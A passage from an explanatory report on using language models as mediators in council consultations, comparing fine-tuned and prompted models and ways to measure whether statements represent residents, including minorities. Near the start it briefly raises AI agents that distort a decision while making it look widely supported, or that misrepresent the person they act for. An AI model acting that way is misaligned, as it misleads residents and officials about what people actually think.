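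*Habermolt* warns that agents could distort a decision while making it seem that many people had taken part, and that the people affected might not notice. Voters can remove a councillor who misrepresents them, but if E's model misrepresents E, only E is likely to notice. Jarrett and colleagues had simulations in mind. If the council wanted to go further and count what the models write, it could require each resident to approve the text first. This would catch many mistakes, but residents would once again have to read drafts.

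## Why fine-tune a model instead of prompting a general one?

The agents on *Habermolt* rely on prompting alone, and the council could do the same with an ordinary chatbot. An official would paste in the five letters, ask for a statement that all five residents could accept, and have a draft within a minute. Fine-tuning a mediator takes much more work. Bakker and colleagues put the cost of their study at about £46,000. That probably leaves out the computing, since paying 3,211 participants for an hour each at the average rate of £15 would cost roughly the same amount.

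The argument for fine-tuning is that telling a model what to do may not teach it how to do it well. A chatbot asked to write for agreement might summarise the letters in turn, or take the majority's side and add a polite sentence about everyone else. Fine-tuning it on thousands of drafts that people rated highly teaches it what readers accept. It can also teach the model a group's way of speaking, as it did for Merrill and Srivastava's simulated councillors.

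Fine-tuning can also train a model to predict how a person will react to a statement, given an opinion they wrote. A prompt can't explain how to do this because nobody knows a rule for it. For example, if E's letter says only that the bus route matters, a mediator has to guess whether E would accept a weekend trial.

### Tuned and prompted versions of one model

Bakker and colleagues made the fairest comparison of this kind, because both sides used the same underlying model. They prompted Chinchilla in two ways. One prompt opened with a few sentences modelled on the reports of citizens' juries, then gave the question and the opinions. The other added three worked examples, each with real opinions and a statement that had scored well. In groups of five, 530 people rated statements from both prompted versions and from the full fine-tuned system, which writes 16 drafts and picks one. Excluding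 ties, the group's mean agreement was higher for the fine-tuned system in over 70% of comparisons.

The results were similar when another 267 people discussed topics that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The model had therefore learned something about writing for agreement beyond British opinion on particular subjects.

The researchers also tested the fine-tuned writer without the reward model, producing a single draft. Fine-tuning the writer raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about half compared with the prompt that contained examples. Using the reward model to choose among 16 drafts raised the odds by a further 13%, or 30% on the new topics. For the later Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues concluded that the choice between drafts mattered most, so it isn't settled which part of a mediator most needs training.

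The three worked examples made no reliable difference to the prompted model. This may be because Chinchilla had written the example statements itself and so had little to learn from them. The fine-tuning examples also came from the models' own drafts, but there were 3,880 of them.

The prompted Chinchilla was a weak baseline by today's standards. Its developers had trained it only to continue text, whereas companies now fine-tune their chatbots to follow instructions before releasing them. Current chatbots may therefore already do some of what Bakker and colleagues had to train their model to do.

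The researchers also fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion weights, a fiftieth of Chinchilla's size, and tested it with 224 people. It beat the two prompted versions of the large model in about 75% and 76% of comparisons, and lost to the large fine-tuned model in 59%. But the small model was trained on drafts and ratings collected using the large one, so the result doesn't show that a council could do without a large model from the start. It does show that a fine-tuned mediator can run with much less computing power once the training data has been collected.

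### Do the results hold for newer models?

In 2024, Tessler and colleagues compared their fine-tuned Chinchilla model with a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model, and found evidence that the fine-tuned model performed better. Their 2026 paper describes this as a test of reward models and attributes the result mainly to training on human preferences. The comparison is therefore evidence about how well the models predict which statements people will like. It doesn't show that Chinchilla writes better statements than Gemini. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also now an old model.

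*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) also found that a fine-tuned model predicted people's judgements of summaries better than prompted models did. In the study, 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion on one of ten questions, then read a summary of other people's opinions and judged how well it represented their own view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it would suit policymaking. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, wrote the summaries. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on 3,600 of the responses and tested it on the other 900. Its predictions correlated with people's judgements at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best prompted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

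The real gap is probably smaller. Six people rated each summary, and the researchers split the responses at random between training and test sets, so the fine-tuned model's training data almost always included other people's ratings of the same summary. The model could have scored well partly by learning which summaries were popular, information the prompted models didn't have. In a separate analysis in the same paper, the prompted models' correlations were around 0.30 to 0.35 for representativeness and policy approval. A test on new questions, like the one Bakker and colleagues ran, would be more convincing.

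The small model also took only about 0.03 seconds per prediction, while most of the prompted models took more than 8 seconds. A simulated election with 1,000 residents and 16 drafts needs 16,000 predictions. Run one after another, these would take about eight minutes with the small model and about a day and a half with one of those prompted models.

One comparison favours prompting. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* ran the Habermas Machine's procedure with a prompted Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and compared the results with statements from the original fine-tuned system. The researchers gave Llama one participant's opinion at a time and measured its perplexity on the finished statement. A statement's score was its highest perplexity for any participant. Lower is better, and the prompted version averaged 9.67, compared with 15.69 for the original.

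This is weak evidence that people would prefer the prompted version. The test covered three questions and had no human raters. Llama also scored text it had written, and a model usually assigns higher probability to its own writing than to another model's. The paper suggests this as a possible reason for the original's poor score. Writing four drafts with Llama and keeping the one that scored best lowered the average to 6.35 without any critiques, so a system can do well on this measure just by optimizing for it.

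Nobody appears to have published the comparison the council would most like to see, in which participants choose between statements from a fine-tuned mediator and statements from a prompted model of 2025 or 2026. The case for fine-tuning the part that writes statements therefore rests mostly on results from a 2022 model. The case for fine-tuning the part that predicts people's reactions is stronger, because the fine-tuned predictor held up against newer models. Jarrett and colleagues also found that fine-tuning improved digital representatives, but their baselines were the same models without fine-tuning.

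### How much can a model learn from 200 opinions?

All these mediators learned from earlier groups. The council might instead want to fine-tune a model on its own residents' views, but the first obstacle is that they would probably write too little text. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote an average of 65 words per opinion. At that rate, five residents would write 325 words and an assembly of 200 would write 13,000, or about 17,000 tokens at roughly four tokens for every three English words. Jiang and colleagues used about 100 million tokens for each party's model. Matching that would take more than a million opinions of this length.

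A model with 70 billion weights would have about four million for each token in the assembly's text. It could store the opinions almost word for word without learning anything general about the people who wrote them.

This problem is called overfitting. During fine-tuning, the model goes through the same examples several times. On the first passes, it can lower its loss by learning patterns that many residents share, such as a tendency to mention parking or the buses. After that, the easiest way to lower the loss further is to memorize the exact wording of each letter. The loss on the training text keeps falling, but the model gets worse at predicting what anyone else would write.

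Developers check for overfitting by setting some examples aside and stopping training when predictions on them no longer improve. Bakker and colleagues stopped training their final writing model after between nine and ten passes over the 3,880 statements. They shuffled the opinions before each pass, so the model rarely received exactly the same prompt twice. Their reward model began to overfit before it had completed one pass through its 10,434 pairs of ratings. The same statements appeared in many pairs, so the data were less varied than the number of pairs suggests.

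With five letters, the council could hardly run this check, because setting B's letter aside would show only whether B writes like the other four. With 200 opinions, it could set aside 40, or about 2,600 words. That is enough to notice severe overfitting but not to choose reliably between two versions of a model.

Memorisation is a related risk, in which the model repeats distinctive passages from its training text. Suppose a resident writes that since her husband's stroke she has had to park outside the chemist. A model trained on her letter ten times might complete "Since my husband's" with the rest of her sentence for anyone who typed those words. She wrote to the council and may not have expected strangers to read about her husband's health. A prompted model can also repeat a private detail, but an official can remove it from the letter before running the model.

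Even if both problems were avoided, fine-tuning would add no information to the 200 opinions. If 120 people favour closure and 80 oppose it, an official can count them. A model fine-tuned on their letters would at best reproduce that split, and the letters would provide no evidence about what the same people think of a new car park.

### Tracing, withdrawing and updating a contribution

A prompt can now easily hold the assembly's 13,000 words. Chinchilla had room for only a handful of opinions, while Tessler and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 could take a thousand. The largest context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once) grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, according to Tessler and colleagues.

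However, a model may not make good use of everything in its prompt. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gave 18 prompted models between 10 and 300 opinions to summarise and scored the summaries with its fine-tuned judge. The average score rose until the models had about 100 opinions, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the models do not benefit from larger sets. Another possible reason for the levelling-off is that the later opinions mostly repeated earlier ones. The average score can also conceal what happens to unusual views.

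If the opinions are in the prompt, the council can also ask the model where each part of a statement came from. An official could number the letters and instruct the model to follow every claim with a letter's number and a short quotation. A simple text search would then show whether the quotation is real. This would help catch the invented opinions that Tessler and colleagues worry about in large groups.

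A real quotation doesn't prove that the claim follows from it, so somebody still has to read both. It also doesn't prove that the letter influenced the draft, since the model may have written the claim first and found a matching sentence afterwards. The official should also list the letters that the model never quoted, because readers can't tell from the references what a statement leaves out.

A fine-tuned mediator can offer this kind of reference because it reads the residents' opinions in its prompt, but a pooled-text model can't, because training on every letter adjusted the same weights. If the mediator's training examples were statements without references, though, it might need more training to add them reliably, whereas a current chatbot will usually try to add them if asked.

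Updating a letter in a prompt is as easy as withdrawing it. If E rewrites the letter after learning about the buses, the next draft will use the new version. Training a pooled-text model further on the new letter wouldn't reliably remove the old objection, so an update would need the same full retraining as a withdrawal. Deleting a letter doesn't retract statements the council has already published or erase copies a chatbot's provider may have kept. The council should therefore find out what the provider stores before it promises residents that they can withdraw.

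Fine-tuned mediators also make withdrawal difficult for the people whose ratings were used to train them. If one of Bakker and colleagues' raters asked to be removed, the researchers would have to retrain the models without that person's ratings. One person among the 1,028 whose ratings they kept probably made little difference to the models, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who had a right to be removed.

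The current residents can still correct a fine-tuned mediator without retraining it. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people how the reward model predicts they will rank the drafts, so that they can fix mistakes as they deliberate. If the model wrongly predicted that E would reject a weekend trial, E could correct it before the simulated election.

### When does each choice make sense?

For a single consultation, the council should put the letters in a prompt. It has too little text to fine-tune a model, and it will probably need to correct or remove some of that text. However, prompting makes the council depend on a general model, which may be slanted, and on a provider that may change the model between consultations. The council should therefore record which version it used.

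Fine-tuning on a group's own text makes more sense when the archive is large and the aim is to study how the group writes or argues. Even then, the people who wrote the archive should be the people the council wants to hear from. If the council wants to know what share of people is on each side, survey answers are better training data than letters, as Suh and colleagues found.

A body that runs many consultations could combine the two methods by fine-tuning a model on earlier groups and prompting it with the current one, as the Habermas Machine already does. This avoids the shortage of text, because each group adds to the training data and the current group needs to supply only its opinions.

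This works only if the earlier groups are a good guide to the present one. Tessler and colleagues report that the 2,110 people whose data trained the Habermas Machine included too few people over 65. The system performed equally well in the more representative citizens' assembly, but an average over 200 people could hide worse predictions for the oldest participants. A town with many pensioners would need to check the predictions for them separately.

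The evidence for fine-tuning is strongest for predicting reactions, so a current chatbot could write the drafts and a small fine-tuned reward model could choose between them. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues expected that fine-tuning a larger model would improve their results. They later noted that the whole system could also be built from prompted chatbots, which would save the cost of collecting ratings.

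The council could test these options by showing its residents two unlabelled drafts in random order, one that the reward model chose and one that the chatbot wrote in a single attempt, and asking which they prefer. This would take residents a few extra minutes. If they showed no preference over a few dozen consultations, the council would have little reason to pay for fine-tuning.

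## How is representativeness measured?

If the residents preferred one unlabelled draft to another, the council would know which was better, but not whether either represented them well, since both might leave out E's bus route. Researchers measure representativeness in several ways, and the same output can do well on one and badly on another. Jarrett and colleagues' standard, that a model should lead the group to the same outcome as the person it represents would, suits digital representatives, but group statements and pooled-text models need other measures.

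### Asking the members

The most direct method is to have people rate the statement. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate each statement on two seven-point scales, one for agreement (from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") and one for quality (from "terrible" to "excellent"). The instructions told participants to judge the writing regardless of whether they agreed with it, and described a good statement as clear and coherent, with a justification for its position.

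People may not be able to separate their agreement with a statement from their judgment of its quality. They may agree with a statement because it is well written, and Bakker and colleagues suspect that some participants also rated statements as high quality because they agreed with them. The researchers warn that confident or authoritative people might then gain more influence over the statement.

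Some ratings are also unreliable. The researchers dropped inconsistent raters from both the training and evaluation data, which excluded 31% of participants. This removes people who clicked at random, but it may also remove people who were undecided.

Agreeing with a statement is also different from finding your view in it. Suppose a draft reports that two residents oppose closure, one of them because of the bus route, and then recommends closing the street. E would disagree with the draft but could hardly say it ignored E's view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* therefore asked people how far a summary represented their perspective, on a scale from "not represented" to "fully represented". That question suits a summary of a consultation, but asking whether residents agree is better if the council plans to act on the statement in their name.

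A vague statement can score well on agreement, like the draft that asked only for a safe and pleasant high street. For this reason, the scoring guide that Ravi and colleagues wrote for their classroom tool rates quality separately from support. It gives the example "the wage should be fair", which may have high support but low quality. *Habermolt* compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations and found that no method did best on both representativeness and how easily a policymaker could act on the result. A council that reports only agreement would therefore tend to favour statements that commit it to very little.

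*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance, which is a good reason to hide who or what wrote each draft. People can also be satisfied with the process but not with the result. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), participants tried three ways of giving their views, in random order and on different topics, and afterwards answered several items, including whether they were satisfied with the process. A resident might enjoy a long interview with a polite AI agent and still find that the final statement left out her main point.

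### Leaving someone out

A statement could also get high agreement because almost anyone would like it. Bakker and colleagues checked for this with an exclusion test. Five people wrote opinions, but for some statements the researchers gave the model only three or four of them, without telling the participants. All five people then rated the result. For each statement, the researchers subtracted the median agreement of the people whose opinions were left out from that of the people whose opinions were included.

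Included people agreed with the statements more than excluded people did, by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their ratings of the statements' quality did not reliably differ, with an average difference of 0.10 points (−0.05 to 0.25). If the model had been writing generic statements, leaving out someone's opinion should not have affected either rating. This is good evidence that the model tailored its statements to the people whose opinions it had read.

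The effect is fairly small, equivalent to about half of the excluded people choosing an answer one step lower. It is also an average, so treatment within the group could be very unequal. Suppose the council runs the test by leaving out one letter at a time, and everyone whose letter the model sees rates the statement 5.

| Letter left out | Drop if the model responds to everyone equally | Drop if it responds only to A |
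|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 2.35 |
| B | 0.47 | 0 |
| C | 0.47 | 0 |
| D | 0.47 | 0 |
| E | 0.47 | 0 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Both models would get the same result in the exclusion test, even though the second would have written the same statement without four of the residents. The council could tell the models apart by looking at each resident's result, or by measuring leave-one-out influence, which is how much the output changes when one contribution is removed.

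Even the second pattern wouldn't prove that the model favoured A. If the council leaves out B's letter, C and D still make the case for closure, so B may be just as happy with the result, whereas A's letter might contain arguments that nobody else makes. The test therefore partly measures how unusual a person's opinion is within the group. It doesn't measure whether the included people are satisfied. If they gave a statement 3 on average and the excluded people gave it 2.5, the model would have tailored the statement to a group that still disliked it.

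### How far apart are two distributions?

Ratings are less useful for a pooled-text model, which should answer as the group would without pleasing anyone in particular. Researchers instead compare the share of the group that gives each answer a, written p(a), with the share of the model's answers, q(a). The total variation distance is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the group and the model never give the same answer. Suppose the group splits 60/40 in favour of closure and the model answers 90/10. The shares differ by 0.3 for "close" and by 0.3 for "stay open", so the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. To match the group, 30 of every 100 answers from the model would have to change from "close" to "stay open".

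The Wasserstein distance, which Suh and colleagues used for their survey predictions, also counts how far each answer has to move. For K answers in order, spaced evenly along a scale of length 1, it is

W(p, q) = [1/(K − 1)] Σₖ |P(k) − Q(k)|

where k runs from 1 to K − 1, P(k) is the share of the group that chose any of the first k answers, and Q(k) is the same share for the model. With only two answers, the sum has one term, |0.6 − 0.9|, so this distance is also 0.3.

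The two measures can differ when there is a middle option. In the table below, nobody in the group supports a weekend trial, and two models each get 40% of the answers wrong.

| | Close | Weekend trial | Stay open | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 60% | 0% | 40% | | |
| First model | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second model | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first model turns every opponent into a supporter of the trial, and the second turns them into supporters of closure. By total variation, the models are equally far from the group. By the Wasserstein distance, the first model's error is half as large, because a trial is halfway between the other two options. That is reasonable if the council wants to know roughly where opinion lies, but less so if it wants to know whether anybody opposes closure, since neither model's answers include any opposition.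 The Wasserstein distance also needs answers with a natural order, so it wouldn't suit a question about which of three streets to close.

Neither distance shows which way the model is wrong. A model that answers 30/70 is also 0.3 away from a group that splits 60/40, but it gets the majority wrong. The 90/10 model gets the majority right but shrinks the minority to a quarter of its real size. An official who wants to predict a vote would prefer the 90/10 model, while A and E might prefer the 30/70 model.

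A small distance can also hide errors about who holds which view. In a town of 100 drivers and 100 cyclists, if 20% of the drivers and all of the cyclists favour closure, overall support is 60%. A model that predicted support from all of the drivers and 20% of the cyclists would have a distance of zero from the whole town, but 0.8 from each group. Measuring each group separately would reveal this mistake, but it wouldn't show whether the model represented anyone's reasons accurately, because a distance compares only the answers.

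### Can another model be the judge?

Asking people to rate every output is slow, so researchers often have a language model do it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested how well this works for summaries of public opinion. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, covers ten questions, of which five offer a choice between two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five are open, such as how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000.

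Language models then wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions. Each of the study's 4,500 raters provided one annotation, judging one summary and comparing it with another.

The researchers gave general-purpose models the same opinions, summaries and instructions, and none of the models' correlations with the human answers passed 0.4. Examples helped a little, with GPT-5 reaching 0.42 for representativeness when given five. The study's fine-tuned judge, DeliberationJudge, reached about 0.48 overall and about 0.50 for representativeness, which means its scores accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in people's representativeness ratings.

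It is hard to know how good a correlation of 0.48 is. The six people who rated each summary had all written different opinions, so no two of them judged it from the same point of view. We therefore can't tell how closely the ratings of two people with the same opinion would have matched. If human ratings are very noisy, 0.48 may be close to the best that any judge could achieve.

DeliberationJudge did worse on questions it hadn't been trained on. The researchers collected another 100 opinions and recruited 100 more raters for each of two new topics, mobile phones in schools and flexible working. The judge's correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also fell from 0.29 to 0.16 for representativeness, so a larger model didn't solve the problem. The high street would be a new topic too, so the council should check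 the judge against ratings from its own residents before trusting it.

### When judges agree with one another

The council has good reason not to trust several model judges just because they agree. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 model judges with human raters on two sets of questions in Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as the human raters did, but they agreed with the raters only 58% to 66% as much. Combining the judges brought the scores closer to what the models had in common, but no closer to the human ratings. Most of the gap between the judges and the raters disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

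Model judges do much better on some tasks. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three models rated the political slant of 200 texts. The median human and model scores correlated at 0.85, and 95% of the scores were within one point of each other. But a text's slant is, at least in principle, the same for every reader, while whether a summary represents E depends on E, and the judge has only E's letter as evidence. Results also vary between tasks within a single study. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge's correlation with people was 0.575 for images but only 0.156 for inventing acronyms.

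Judges are usually better at comparing models than at judging single cases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people and model judges rate 300 samples of AI behaviour for traits such as deference and guardedness. For single samples, the correlations between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.60. They rose substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each of the 25 models, because many of the errors cancelled out. A judge could therefore help the council identify which chatbot usually writes better summaries and still be wrong about whether this summary represents E.

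*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also checked whether DeliberationJudge ranked the five summary-writing models in the same order as people did. The rankings matched perfectly for informativeness, but the correlation was only 0.60 for representativeness. Five models are too few for such a result to mean much. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) also found a correlation of 0.60 across five models, and calculated that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong 28% of the time.

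DeliberationBank's ranking of 18 models from 2024 and 2025 rests entirely on the judge's scores. GPT-5-mini came first with 0.622 and Qwen3-0.6B last with 0.550, on a scale from 0 to 1. The published margins of error are about 0.005, but they come from repeating the summaries and don't include the judge's mistakes. The ranking is reasonable evidence that a very small model writes worse summaries than a large one, but not enough to tell which of the leading models is best.

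### Minorities and input order in DeliberationBank

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about American tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who answered "yes" as the minority. The models summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question, and DeliberationJudge estimated how well each summary represented each person.

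Every model scored lower for the minority. The gap reached 0.08 on the tariff question and was about 0.02 on the AI question. One point on the five-point scale that people used corresponds to 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the largest gap equals nearly two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale. It was also slightly larger than the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores.

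People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used software to find unusual opinions on all ten original questions. These opinions scored, on average, 0.0364 lower than the rest. When the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.0011. Each model's average gap was between 0.031 and 0.040, so choosing a different model would hardly have helped.

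The random comparison shows that the gap isn't just noise from measuring small groups, but it could still come from a fault in the judge, which may have learned less about unusual opinions because it had fewer examples of them. The researchers could test this by asking minority participants to rate the summaries themselves. A gap also isn't always unfair. A summary that gives 5% of its space to a view held by 5% of the group is proportionate, but those people may still feel poorly represented by a single sentence.

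The order of the opinions seemed to matter less. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab's abstract for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* names input order as a possible source of bias. A later version tested this by having GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarise the first 500 and then all 1,000 comments on each of the two questions. The researchers averaged the representativeness scores in blocks of 20 positions in the list and found no consistent rise or fall from start to end.

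That suggests there are no large effects, but the scores varied enough from block to block to hide a small one. A stricter test would move the same opinion to different places in the list and compare its scores. The council could easily do this by shuffling its letters and running the model again.

### The people an average leaves out

A statement can have a high average score even if it leaves out one participant's view. In one of the groups that Bakker and colleagues describe, four people considered whether to ban smoking in the home. The model's statement opposed a ban because the home is a private space. Three participants gave it 5, 7 and 7 out of 7. The fourth, the only one who had wanted smoking banned everywhere, gave it 3. The statement included none of that person's argument about pressure on health services, yet its mean score of 5.5 could be read as broad agreement.

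The council should therefore report the lowest rating as well as the mean. In a group of five, this draws attention to the person most likely to object. In a group of 200, somebody will probably give even an excellent statement the lowest possible rating, perhaps by mistake. For a group that large, the share of people who disagree, or the average of the lowest tenth of ratings, would be more informative than the lowest rating.

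Averages can also hide a subgroup's disapproval. Suppose 160 of 200 residents drive, and 90% of them approve of a statement, but only 30% of the 40 who don't drive approve. Overall approval is 78%. A second statement that 70% of each group approved of would have lower overall approval, but far more of the residents who don't drive would approve of it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), which is about how AI systems should answer political questions, proposes aiming for equal approval across the sides. It acknowledges that this gives each person on the smaller side more weight, but argues that people on every side should be willing to keep using the same source of information. A council that wants all its residents to trust a consultation might accept the same argument.

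Someone still has to choose the subgroups. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* would identify them from the distribution of opinions, counting any side whose view enough people hold. That would include opponents of closing the street but might miss disabled residents who disagree about closure but share a need for parking. The council could choose such groups before collecting ratings, based on what it knows about who depends on the street. If it waits until the ratings are in, it can pick the groups that make the statement look good.

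*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) points out that averaging, weighting or dividing up disagreement each creates a particular account of the group, which may favour some people's interpretation of it over others'. Small subgroups also give imprecise results. If 5 of 10 disabled residents approve of a statement, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way. The council should publish the number of people in the subgroup alongside the percentage, and read what those ten people wrote.

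### The people nobody asked

All these measures compare an output only with the people who took part. Suppose 40% of a town favours closing the high street, but 60% of those who write to the council do, because the cycling club asked its members to send letters. A model that reproduced the letters' 60/40 split would have a distance of zero from the people who wrote but 0.2 from the town, and it would report the wrong majority for the town. The writers might still rate its summary highly, and the exclusion test might show that it had used every letter.

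Neither better models nor more letters collected in the same way can correct this. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that anyone who gathers opinions must examine who was excluded. It also advises against forcing disagreements into an average.

The experiments have the same limitation. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting paid British volunteers online made the groups less diverse, and that the resulting statements may reflect these people's views too closely. They also suggest that participants agreed more from the start because they were similar. A statement that pleases five fairly similar people might do much worse in a group with deeper disagreements, so the same model could seem more representative just because the researchers had recruited people who already agreed more.

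DeliberationBank's researchers aimed for a representative sample of Americans, but they recruited through a paid online platform. They trained DeliberationJudge on these people's ratings, so a council that used it would be applying their standards. Recruitment also affects what the ratings mean, because the 4,500 raters were not the people whose opinions the models had summarised. If a model accurately summarised ten opinions and none of them matched a rater's view, she could truthfully answer that the summary didn't represent her. Her low rating would count against the model even though it resulted from which opinions were sampled.

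Weighting can help when the council knows how its sample differs from the town. If pensioners make up 30% of residents but 10% of those who replied, the council can give each pensioner's rating a weight of 3 and everyone else's a weight of about 0.78, which brings the pensioners' share up to 30%. This works only if the pensioners who replied think like those who didn't, which is doubtful if the others stayed silent because they can't use the online form. Weighting also can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down, such as the distance from the bus stop to the chemist.

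A better check would be to choose households at random, visit those that hadn't replied, and ask them to rate the draft and name anything it missed. Some would still refuse, so the council should publish how many households it approached and how many took part.

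## Which views are lost or distorted?

The council's statement can still misrepresent the views of residents who wrote letters. A mediator may give a minority less weight than its numbers justify, or fill gaps in the letters with opinions from its training. This can happen even when every resident writes the same amount and nobody tries to dominate.

### How much weight did minorities get?

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the Habermas Machine gave minority views too little weight by measuring each text's position between "yes" and "no". They used a sentence encoder, which turns a passage into a list of numbers (here 768) called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For each question, the researchers embedded two reference sentences, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes" and its opposite.

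Let y be the embedding of the "yes" sentence, n that of the "no" sentence, and x that of the text. If the scale runs from 0 at "no" to 1 at "yes", the text's position score is

s(x) = (x − n) · (y − n) / ‖y − n‖²

This keeps only the part of the text's meaning that lies along the line between the two reference sentences. The researchers then looked for the weights wᵢ that best reproduced the score of a group statement g from the scores of the members' opinions xᵢ:

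s(g) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ s(xᵢ), where every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

The minority's weight is the sum of wᵢ over the members whose own ratings put them on the less popular side. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their weight rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority.

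The rise is modest. Suppose the letters from B, C and D score 0.8, and those from A and E score 0.2. Adding 0.07 to the minority's weight moves the statement's score by 0.042, or 7% of the distance between the two sides.

The stance score is also imprecise. The scores of people's own opinions correlated at 0.64 with their ratings of the bare position, so they accounted for 41% of the variation in those ratings. Errors in the scores tend to move the minority's estimated weight towards its share of the group. If the scores reflected only the topic plus random error, the best prediction of the statement's score would be an equal average of all five opinions' scores, because that cancels out the most error. A minority of two would then get a weight of 0.40, its share of the group, even though the scores contained nothing about anyone's stance. The match between 29% and 0.29 is therefore weaker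 evidence of fairness than it looks. The rise to 0.36 is better evidence, since random error of this kind wouldn't raise the weight above the minority's share.

The model's group statements scored between the group's lowest-scoring and highest-scoring opinions 96% of the time. A sixth opinion like the other five would do so about two-thirds of the time, so the statements do look like compromises. But a statement that copied one member's opinion would also fall within that range.

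The score also doesn't account for reasons. A and E both oppose closure, so a draft that gave A's reasons but left out E's bus route could score the same as one that included it. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues called the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new framings that go beyond combining the original opinions.

Outside readers saw no reliable difference between the machine and amateur mediators in including the minority's view, but they judged only first drafts. The minority's measured weight was proportional at that stage. The extra weight appeared only in the revised statements, so the two results are compatible.

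People also drifted towards the majority despite the extra weight. Across the main experiments, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. Random changes of mind would have favoured the minority, because the majority has more members to lose, so the drift was probably real. Tessler and colleagues found no link between the drift and the share of the statements a group read that leaned towards the majority. This makes it less likely that people in the minority changed their minds because the machine repeatedly showed them the majority's view.

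The minority's gain depended on a second round. If the council skipped the critiques, or if A and E didn't come back to write them, the result would probably be closer to the first one. Minority views might fare worse in a large consultation, since every model in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* represented minority opinions less well than other opinions when it summarised 1,000 opinions at once.

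### How a search for approval leaves views out

A mediator that selects the most acceptable draft can omit a view even if it could state that view accurately. Suppose adding a sentence about the bus route would raise E's agreement by 2 points but lower each of the other four members' agreement by 0.6, because it complicates the statement. The mean would fall by 0.08, so a system that maximised the mean would leave the sentence out.

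An election between the two drafts wouldn't help E either. The shorter draft would win by four to one, even if the others only slightly preferred it, because rankings don't record how strongly people feel. Choosing the draft with the higher minimum predicted score would keep the sentence if E was the least satisfied resident and the reward model predicted E's score correctly.

The sentence about the bus route also has to appear in a draft before anyone can choose it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their only step to make the candidate statements diverse was to prevent exact duplicates. If each draft had a 10% chance of mentioning the bus route, there would be a 19% chance that none of the 16 did. If each had a 3% chance, there would be a 61% chance that none did. An official could reduce this risk by asking for one draft built around each letter and adding those drafts to the other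 candidates.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate such systems on the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction. It warns that values such as an equal voice may clash with people's wish for validation and dislike of conflict. For example, four residents would be slightly happier without the bus sentence, but the council needs to know about the problem before it closes the street.

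### Opinions already in the model

Models also come with opinions from their training. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine language models. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer with how 60 demographic groups had answered. Their score is one minus the Wasserstein distance, averaged over the questions, so 1 is a perfect match. By this measure, all 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was.

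Two models from the study show the effect that further training can have. OpenAI trained davinci only on internet text, but it also trained text-davinci-003 on human ratings of the model's answers.

| Match with each group's answers | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 |

The model trained on ratings matched all three groups less well, with the smallest drop for liberals. The match fell because the model typically gave one answer a probability above 0.99, while people in every group disagreed among themselves. If 60% of a group favours closure, a model that always gives the majority's answer is at a distance of 0.4 from the group, while one that picks between the two answers at random is at a distance of only 0.1.

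On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came closest to the most common answers of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. When Santurkar and colleagues told the models to answer as a member of a particular group, most models matched that group somewhat better, but they still matched some groups better than others.

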